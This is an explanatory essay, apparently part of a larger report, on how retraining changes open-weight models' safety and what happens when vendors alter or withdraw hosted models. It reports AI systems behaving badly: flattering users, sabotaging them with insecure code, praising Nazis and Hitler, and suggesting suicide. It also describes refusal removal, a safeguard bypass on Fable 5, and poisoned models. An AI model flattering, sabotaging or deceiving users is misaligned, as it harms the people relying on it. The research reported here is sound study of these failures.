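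Removing a model's refusals may also change how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time, and a user can check this by running the altered model and the original on cases with known outcomes. For any comparison, both versions need to receive exactly the same text, because a badly formatted message can affect a model's answers in ways that look like a change in character.

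Other tests should cover situations where the original model might have refused. A user can ask the altered model to summarise a file that doesn't exist, or to answer a question that lacks a vital fact, and check whether its reply mentions what is missing. Anyone planning to offer the model to the public should also test how it replies to people in distress, and have people check the replies. Long summaries are a good test for a retrained model because a reader can check each statement against the source.

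Counting refusals also requires care. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that partly removing refusals from Gemma 2 9B often turned open refusals into deflections, in which the model changes the subject without saying no. In one test, open refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 75%, but more than half of the changed replies were deflections. A program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" would count these deflections as compliance.

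All these comparisons need a copy of the original model. A user who downloads an altered open-weight model can usually get one, but an employee who uses the same model through a company's internal chat page may not know that anyone altered it, and has nothing to compare it with.

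## What retraining breaks, and whether users can build safety of their own

Most people who retrain an open-weight model want it to solve their kind of problem or write in their house style, not to remove its refusals. Retraining often changes its other behaviour too, which they don't expect. Retraining on harmless examples can weaken refusals, and retraining on bad examples of one narrow kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Both effects vary so much between models that users have to test for them. Users can also add their own safeguards, and the ones they put around a model are easier to check and change than the ones they train into it.

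### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) retrained two chat models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They retrained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's service, and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on their own computers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. After training on a popular collection called Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. A second collection, Dolly, did somewhat less damage.

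Nothing in these collections encourages harm, so screening them for harmful examples would not have helped. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety tuning, or that training purely for helpfulness conflicted with it. Adding refusal examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to about 20%, and 1,000 such examples worked no better than 250.

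Two later studies from Canada's National Research Council make the evidence less clear. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They tested the models on 440 harmful requests after each pass through the data.

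The models complied more often after training in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. At one stage of training on Dolly, Llama complied with 73% of the requests under one random seed and 82% under another. Even a single finished model, when asked twice for an insult aimed at Asian students, rebuked the user once and wrote xenophobic abuse the other time.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which did much less harm, so the damage seems to come mainly from the new answers rather than from retraining itself. A user might limit it by letting the model draft the training answers and correcting only what is wrong. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned but links to their plain pretrained versions, which have little safety tuning to lose. If Fraser and colleagues used those versions, part of the rise may just come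 from the models learning to follow instructions.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks with checkable answers. For each task they picked the most accurate retrained version, which a user would probably deploy, and asked it 1,840 unsafe questions. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, judged the answers, and the table shows the percentage it marked as harmful.

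| Training task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School maths problems | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases, but by less than three points in eight of those 11. Qwen 4B, the least safe model to begin with, became much safer on three of the four tasks.

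The two largest increases are probably measurement errors. The multiple-choice task taught the models to answer with a single letter, and the Qwen models began to answer dangerous questions in much the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Replying "C" to a request for a bomb recipe doesn't help anyone build a bomb, but a model that answers this way also wouldn't help a person in crisis.

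Other results depended on how safety was measured. After training on maths, Llama 8B looked safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. When Llama 1B was trained longer on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer of its answers as harmful, but a second judge rated it as complying more often.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tried SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the changes made in retraining to keep them in line with a model's safety tuning. It requires the weights of the plain pretrained model and the finished chat model, so a user can apply it only if the vendor has published both. On the multiple-choice task, it cut Llama 1B's harmful answers from 10.7% to 3.1% but lowered accuracy by about five points. On the science questions, it left Qwen 8B less accurate and less safe than ordinary retraining did.

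A user can't predict from any of this what a particular training run will do. They can find out by comparing the retrained model with the original, as with a model whose refusals somebody has removed, but one run and one judge's score aren't enough.

### From insecure code to bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them of the flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this side effect emergent misalignment.

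The effect is real, but its size depends on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from the original study. Training on secure code didn't cause the problem. In the other experiment, the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and the problem didn't appear on the standard questions. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change. It apparently mattered that the assistant in the original examples was sabotaging people who trusted it.

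OpenAI researchers proposed what is now the leading explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by retraining models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then separated GPT-4o's internal signals into many patterns and looked for those that had grown stronger after retraining. One, which they named the "toxic persona", is active in ordinary text mostly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better.

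On this account, a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model take on that character's other habits too. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* gives another reason the change spreads. A model can learn the narrow bad habit alone if the training includes an extra constraint, but general misalignment fits the examples better and is more stable.

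Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists rival accounts based on the intent that the data implies and on the training process itself. Each account rests on different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them properly against each other.

### Which models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, training one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. They then had the copies complete unfinished sentences. When a sentence began with a friend's betrayal, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the friend with a gun. But only two of the 12 models became consistently worse, and both had more than 200 billion weights, far more than most users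 can run.

That would be reassuring if insecure code were the only danger. Domingues and colleagues used 13 training sets, including wrong financial advice, flattery and invented facts, on eight open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights. For each kind of bad behaviour, they measured how much of the remaining room to get worse a model had used up. If *r* is the rate of bad answers before training and *r′* the rate after it, the score is:

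(*r′* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

A model whose share of bad answers rises from 10% to 55% scores 0.5, because it rose by 45 percentage points out of a possible 90. Averaged over all the training sets and eight kinds of behaviour, Ministral 3 14B scored 0.565, Llama 3.3 70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8 27B 0.001. Model size made no clear difference. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

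The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Domingues and colleagues' experiment, models trained on insecure code also scored zero on Betley's eight questions, although they became more discriminatory. Other kinds of bad data had much stronger effects on models of modest size.

The extreme scores are also hard to interpret. Ministral lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The training method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual design untouched, so its near-zero score may not mean it would resist other kinds of training. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and their scores could change with a different seed, as Fraser and colleagues' results did.

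### Repairs that pass the usual tests

Wang and colleagues found that the misalignment GPT-4o developed after training on insecure code was easy to undo. Training the model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced the share to 0.5%.

A later paper, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), casts doubt on such quick recoveries. It describes a repair that also seemed almost immediate, but the researchers traced it largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once they made the lengths similar, they could switch the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

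Dubiński and colleagues found that further training meant to repair a model can also hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions, but it gave a few when asked to format its answers like computer code.

The effect was much larger when good and bad data were mixed from the start. When one fifth of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions but to 22.3% of the same questions in the code format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

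If a company finds bad examples in its training data and adds many good ones, the model may pass a published safety test but still misbehave in the company's own work, because that work resembles the training data. The company should also test the model with safety questions that match the training data in format and subject.

It may be better to stop training sooner. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the models learned most of the task before they began to misbehave. Stopping just before that point kept 93% of task performance on average, although one run kept only 75%. When they trained models on medical data instead, stopping early avoided a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule but found no strong run that fitted the task about as well and behaved better in general.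 Stopping early is still worth trying because it takes little extra work. A user can save several versions during training and test each for both skill and safety.

### Guard models and chosen characters

Hartford's composable alignment works only if people can add values to a model without changing much else about it. The experiments above are evidence against this for anything added by training, but rules kept outside the weights avoid this problem.

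A guard model is the main way to apply such rules. Llama Guard was trained on a fixed list of hazards and labels each message or answer as safe or unsafe according to that list. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy written by the operator, along with the message, and reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. The operator can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

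Qi and colleagues' paper contains some early evidence for the written-policy approach. They ran 100 openly harmful requests, with their answers, through three moderation tools, which flagged between 4% and 17% of the requests and between 17% and 27% of the answers. GPT-4, prompted with the written policy and a scoring guide, gave all 100 the worst score. The gap is very large, but the tools are from 2023, and the test included no harmless messages, so it didn't measure false alarms.

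A guard that reasons needs more computing power, because it has to process the whole policy with every message and generate its reasoning before it decides. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has about 20 billion weights, more than many of the models it might protect. OpenAI cautions that it can be slow and expensive to run, and that a filter trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples may do better on a complex risk. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion weights and is cheaper to run, but its trouble with single-letter answers shows how badly a guard can misjudge text unlike anything in its training.

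Users can also train a model to have a particular character. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya and colleagues trained three open-weight models to take on 11 characters from written descriptions. These characters withstood prompts meant to break them better than characters set through a system prompt, and the models lost little ability. This is good evidence that users can give a model lasting traits. One of the 11 characters was malevolent, so people can also use the method to make a model harmful.

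The model a user starts from matters. Wang and colleagues examined an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained without examples of refusals, so that it would answer every request. Nobody had tried to make it cruel, but it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't asked about it, which OpenAI had not previously known. Retraining it on harmless text written by people made the problem worse. A model that learned to refuse and later had its refusals removed may behave differently, but this case shows that a model without refusals can have dangerous habits that nobody chose and that a user might not think to test for.

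Further training can restore some safeguards, as it did in Halloran's edited models. After Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on openly harmful answers, 91.8% of its responses to harmful requests got the worst score. Adding an equal number of refusals to the data cut that to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. A user who wants refusals will usually do better to adjust the vendor's than to remove them and train new ones.

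### A clinic's model

Suppose a pain clinic runs an open-weight model on its own computers so that patients' messages never leave the building. Patients ask about missed doses, side effects and which medicines they can combine. The model has to discuss overdoses, because someone who has taken a dose twice by mistake needs a quick answer, but it must not tell a suicidal patient what dose would be fatal.

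The clinic first needs to write a policy, which clinicians should organize by situation instead of topic. For a routine question, the model answers from the clinic's current medicines list. For a possible accidental overdose, it immediately gives the emergency number and the urgent steps. When a patient shows signs of despair, it gives no amounts, asks about immediate safety and alerts the duty nurse. A question with no context, such as "How much is too much?", is harder to handle. The model could give the prescribed limit and ask what has happened. The same policy can go into both the system prompt and a guard model.

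The clinic has an advantage over a vendor because it knows what each patient takes, may know who has been at risk before, and can phone its patients. This gives it some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor think no model can get from a request alone.

Written instructions from clinicians were enough to improve the replies in Goel and colleagues' tests, so the clinic may not need to train the model. Doses belong in a list that staff can correct, because a model may get them wrong.

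If the clinic retrains the model, perhaps to make it write more plainly, clinicians should check the training examples. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when a quarter of the health advice in the training data was subtly wrong, and subtle errors did slightly more harm on average than obvious ones. A quarter is a large share, but one outdated guideline copied into hundreds of answers could reach it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that training on misaligned examples weakened internal patterns linked to refusal, empathy and crisis response, which this clinic needs most. The training data should also include good replies to people in crisis, and shouldn't consist only of short codes or one-word answers.

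Testing would probably take the most work. The clinic should ask the original and the retrained model the same questions, several times each, both in patients' everyday words and in the style of the training examples. Clinicians need to read many of the replies, because passing a small test is weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that mishandles 1% of crisis messages has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 30 tests, a model that fails 9% of the time has about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

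Some failures will therefore reach patients, so the clinic needs a guard model and a person to catch them. In a hypothetical example, patients send 2,000 messages a week, ten of them from people at risk. The model mishandles one in ten of those messages. The guard model catches four in five of the mishandled cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other messages.

- Mishandled by the model: 10 × 0.1 = 1 a week
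- Missed by the guard as well: 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 a week, or about 10 a year
- False alarms: 1,990 × 0.02 ≈ 40 a week

Ten missed patients a year is too many. A vendor with millions of users could not review its false alarms by hand, but a nurse can check the clinic's six a day, so the clinic could make its guard more sensitive. If the guard then caught 19 out of 20 mishandled cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the other messages, the nurse would have about 100 false alarms a week and the clinic would miss two or three patients a year. The clinic could well miss more, because a message vague enough to mislead the model may also mislead the guard. Someone must also be available at night, and the clinic has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the guard or the policy.

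With a hosted model, the vendor's filters and monitoring would do part of this. GPT-4o-mini became less harmful when Fraser and colleagues retrained it through OpenAI's service on the same kinds of data that had made the open models comply more. The service's log also listed a safety evaluation that they did not have to set up.

This protection has gaps. Dubiński and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on insecure code and poisoned recipes, and its checks evidently didn't stop them. OpenAI also warned Fraser and colleagues that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of their test questions asked for political persuasion. They couldn't resolve the matter in time, so they dropped those questions. A clinic that sends a hosted model hundreds of test messages about suicide might have its account flagged too.

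The vendor also can't check a prescription or send a nurse, so the clinic would have to write most of its policy anyway. A clinic with nobody to do the testing is probably still better off with a hosted model. One with technical staff and clinicians to spare could build a system that suits its patients better and keeps their messages private.

These safeguards work because the clinic wants them. Whoever controls the computer can switch off the guard, delete the rule about despair or train the model to be cruel, and the patients can't prevent it. If the clinic published its retrained model, other people would get the weights but not the guard, the logs or the nurse. Stopping an operator who doesn't want the safeguards would take protection that survives changes to the weights, which is much harder to build.

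## What happens when a vendor changes or withdraws a model

A clinic that chooses a hosted model gets the vendor's filters and monitoring, but the vendor can change the model that patients talk to or take it away. Vendors have used this power to repair serious faults within days, though they had caused some of those faults. In June 2026 the US government used Anthropic's control over access to take two models away from everyone. Vendor control protects users well against faults that the vendor notices and wants to fix, but much less against the vendor's own decisions or those of a government that can give the vendor orders.

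### GPT-4o learns to flatter

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

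The results of OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company decided to trust the users' reaction. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference. At the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

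By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days from the first release to the full repair.

Someone running a downloaded model would have received the bad update only by choosing to install it. But if the fault had been in the version they first downloaded, OpenAI could not have repaired their copy. The user might also have taken much longer to notice the fault, because they would have seen only their own conversations and might have taken the model's repeated praise as a sign that their ideas were good. OpenAI had feedback from a very large number of people but still missed the problem until after release.

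OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's personality as a reason to stop a release, and to announce even subtle updates. These promises are useful, but ChatGPT's users have to rely on OpenAI to keep them.

### Grok's changing instructions

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, shows how much a vendor can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. On 14 May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed quickly because Grok answers in public. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could check them.

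xAI had published Grok's prompt, so in July outsiders could read a new instruction telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that it could support. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI removed the instruction, apologised, and blamed an update that was separate from the language model and had been active for 16 hours. Publishing the prompt helped people work out what might have gone wrong, but it gave them no way to stop the change.

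Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of women, and some of children, into sexualised pictures, many of which appeared publicly on X. X first restricted image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, whoever asked. One rule for all users makes sense here because the people in the photographs had no say in how anyone set up the model. They would have been better off if X had made the rule before the pictures spread.

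Changes to a private assistant are harder to spot than changes to a bot that posts in public. Anthropic planned to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling users. After an outcry, it agreed to make those safeguards visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff". Earlier that year, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse.

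### The order to suspend Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

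Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but never one this broad. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order reached people inside the United States because export rules treat giving a foreigner access there as exporting the technology to that person's home country.

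A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the order. They had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order removed a hosted model while people could still download one with the ability that had caused the alarm.

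Officials disagreed. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" in how Anthropic had released Fable.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's position awkward as well. Its *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that Anthropic had described Mythos as too powerful to release, then argued that the bypass revealed nothing special. Both claims can be true, since a bypass may give access only to a model's ordinary skills. Officials may have feared that the next bypass would give access to more powerful ones. But if Anthropic's tests are accurate, it is hard to justify cutting off every foreign user over this finding.

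Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order came without a transparent legal process or detailed reasons.

### How the suspension ended

The government let Mythos 5 return first, approving access on 26 June for a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group was made up of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

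In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. Customers got back a slightly different product, because Anthropic had also trained a new filter. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

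Because Anthropic still held the weights, it could repair the weakness for all users within weeks, which is the advantage that supporters of vendor control claim for it. But because one company controlled the model, a government letter to that company was enough to stop a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Other vendors can expect similar pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The official who spoke to Axios said any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

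### What customers did

The immediate damage was limited because, as the research firm Gartner noted, organisations had had access to Fable 5 for only three days. But some people had already started to rely on it. A writer at ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, described a development project that stopped because Anthropic's older models did the work much less accurately.

In Europe the order caused more alarm than disruption. French politicians from rival parties called for less dependence on American technology. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, called the order a "kill switch", but an article by the privacy association IAPP rejected that interpretation. Americans lost the models too, so the order was probably not aimed specifically at Europe. European customers still lost the service because of a dispute in which they had no say.

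Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously. Concerns about cost and performance may also make companies slow to move. In research by the cloud company CUDO Compute, reported by Birchall (2026) in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, while 43% said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty. CUDO sells computing services, so it has an interest in the subject. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* likewise describes businesses resisting the idea of buying local.

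Chinese companies saw the shutdown as an opportunity. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and said that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the shutdown. Investors were reacting to the new model as well as to Anthropic's troubles. Gordon adds that Chinese companies made the previous week's four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Most of that week came before the order, so the ranking is weak evidence of how customers responded to it.

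### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon dispute began because the customer wanted the vendor to have less say. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a special version named Claude Gov. The contract allowed its use for analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

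In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen what AI could do in surveillance. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that governments normally reserve for foreign adversaries.

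Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate laws. A federal judge barred the Pentagon from enforcing its directive, according to Mishcon de Reya, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to pause one of the two designations, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the other designation. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little control Anthropic had over Claude Gov after delivering it. The company could not see directly how the department used the model. A monitor gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything, so the company had only the contract to enforce its two restrictions.

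The department first justified the designation by saying that Anthropic kept back-door access to the deployed model. It later retreated from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining justification was that it did not trust a company that had criticised it publicly. The court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process beforehand, and broken the supply-chain law it relied on. The court added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

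The government argued that this ruling did not affect the designation before the appeals court, which was made under a different law. On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). He also held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary of War's job, according to Krumins and Ligon's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

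Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to Krumins and Ligon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. In mid-November the case was still open and the appeals ruling stood.

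The department's distrust is reasonable up to a point. A vendor doesn't need a back door to influence a model, because it trains every version it delivers. This is true of all vendors, including those that publish their weights. If the department downloaded an open-weight model, the maker couldn't change that copy later, but the department would still depend on what the maker had trained into it.

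The restrictions would have protected people who were not Anthropic's customers, such as Americans whom the government might put under surveillance. Anthropic could defend the restrictions only if it was willing to lose the contract, and it did lose the government's business. A vendor that needed the money more might have given in.

### Fixed versions, notice and contracts

Ordinary customers can't threaten a vendor, but they can get some stability without owning a model. OpenAI and Anthropic let developers request a dated version of a model instead of the newest one, and promise not to change that version's weights. A business that used a dated version of GPT-4o in April 2025 would have avoided the update OpenAI made in ChatGPT that caused the model to flatter users.

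A dated version keeps the weights fixed, but the vendor can still change its filters, its account rules and its part of the system prompt. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 could interrupt a customer's programming work even if the model itself stayed the same. A business can detect such changes by regularly running the same set of typical requests, but it can't reverse them.

Vendors also retire old versions, usually with notice. Anthropic has promised developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. That would probably give the pain clinic enough time to compare a replacement with the old model and have clinicians read the answers, whereas customers had only hours in June 2026. The clinic would still have to switch eventually, even if the old model suited its patients better.

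Contracts helped little in that case. Most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations, according to Mishcon de Reya, which advises customers to find out what remedies they have, if any. Service contracts commonly promise that a system will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about nine hours of failure a year. Eighteen days without a model would reduce the figure to about 95%. But if the contract permits suspension, those days may well not count, and a refund would not finish the interrupted work. Forrester's *Total Recall* concludes that a model's availability is no longer purely a matter for service contracts.

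A large customer can negotiate better terms. Claude Gov ran on other companies' platforms, where Anthropic could neither monitor nor block its use. This gave the department much of the stability of owning a model, but not the right to use it as it liked. Few businesses could get such terms for a vendor's best model. Most would do better to keep a second model tested and ready, preferably one that doesn't depend on the same company or government.

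The table compares a dated version of a hosted model with a downloaded copy, the dependable base that the UK AI Security Institute values.

| Event | Dated hosted version | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the model | The old weights stay available until the vendor retires them | The old weights stay in place |
| The vendor changes a filter | The change applies at once | Nothing changes |
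| Someone finds a serious fault | The vendor can filter, repair or withdraw the model | The owner has to learn of the fault and deal with it |
| The vendor retires the model | The customer has to move, usually after a notice period | The owner can keep using it |
| A government orders the vendor to stop | Access can end within hours | The copy still works |

Models that offer this stability are less capable than the leading hosted models. On the institute's computer-security tests, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it tried, performed like leading hosted models from four to seven months earlier. That lag may hardly matter to a clinic that answers questions about missed doses, but it could matter a great deal to a company defending its network against attackers with newer tools.

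A sensible customer might use a hosted model for work that needs the strongest abilities and a downloaded one for work that can't stop. Although nobody can switch off a downloaded copy remotely, a government can still forbid hospitals or banks to use a particular model. Most would obey, but someone who wanted the model for a crime would have the least reason to delete it.

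## What a user can learn from having the weights

A downloaded copy of a model stays the same until its owner changes it, so the owner can examine it for as long as they like. They can check with near certainty whether two copies are identical, but can get only tentative evidence about whether a model hides a behaviour nobody has seen yet. In audits so far, having the weights has helped mainly by letting auditors control exactly what text the model receives and retrain it to see what changes. Reading a model's internal signals has produced some impressive laboratory results but has been less dependable in audits.

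### File fingerprints

Comparing cryptographic hashes is the most certain check a user can make, and one of the easiest. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. If the hash of a download matches the one the vendor published, the two files are the same for all practical purposes.

An attacker who can replace a model might also replace its published fingerprint, so some vendors sign their fingerprints. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, has a standard for listing the fingerprints of all a model's files and signing the list with a single digital signature. NVIDIA signs every model in its own catalogue this way. A signature would expose tampering like that in PoisonGPT, an open model that security researchers altered to spread a false fact. But Google (2023), which uses that example,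 warns that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model.

A vendor can sign a model that is dangerous or badly made. The outdated formatting file that spoiled one of Fafuła's trials came with the altered Gemma, so a signature from the altered model's developer would have covered that file too. An attacker can also hide ordinary malware in a model's files so that it runs when a user loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as the first defence against this.

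### Tracing a model's ancestry

Even slight retraining changes a model's fingerprint, so identifying the original model requires statistical methods. The model's origin matters for safety because a fault in one model may also be present in others derived from it.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares two models' weights to test whether the models were trained independently. Reordering a model's internal units, together with their connections, leaves its answers unchanged, and two models trained separately would share the same order only by chance. One version of the test measures how similar the two sets of weights are, then shuffles the order of one model's units 99 times and measures again after each shuffle. For independently trained models, the chance that the original order gives a closer match than every shuffle is one in 100. The researchers checked their tests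 on 21 models of the same design whose ancestry was public.

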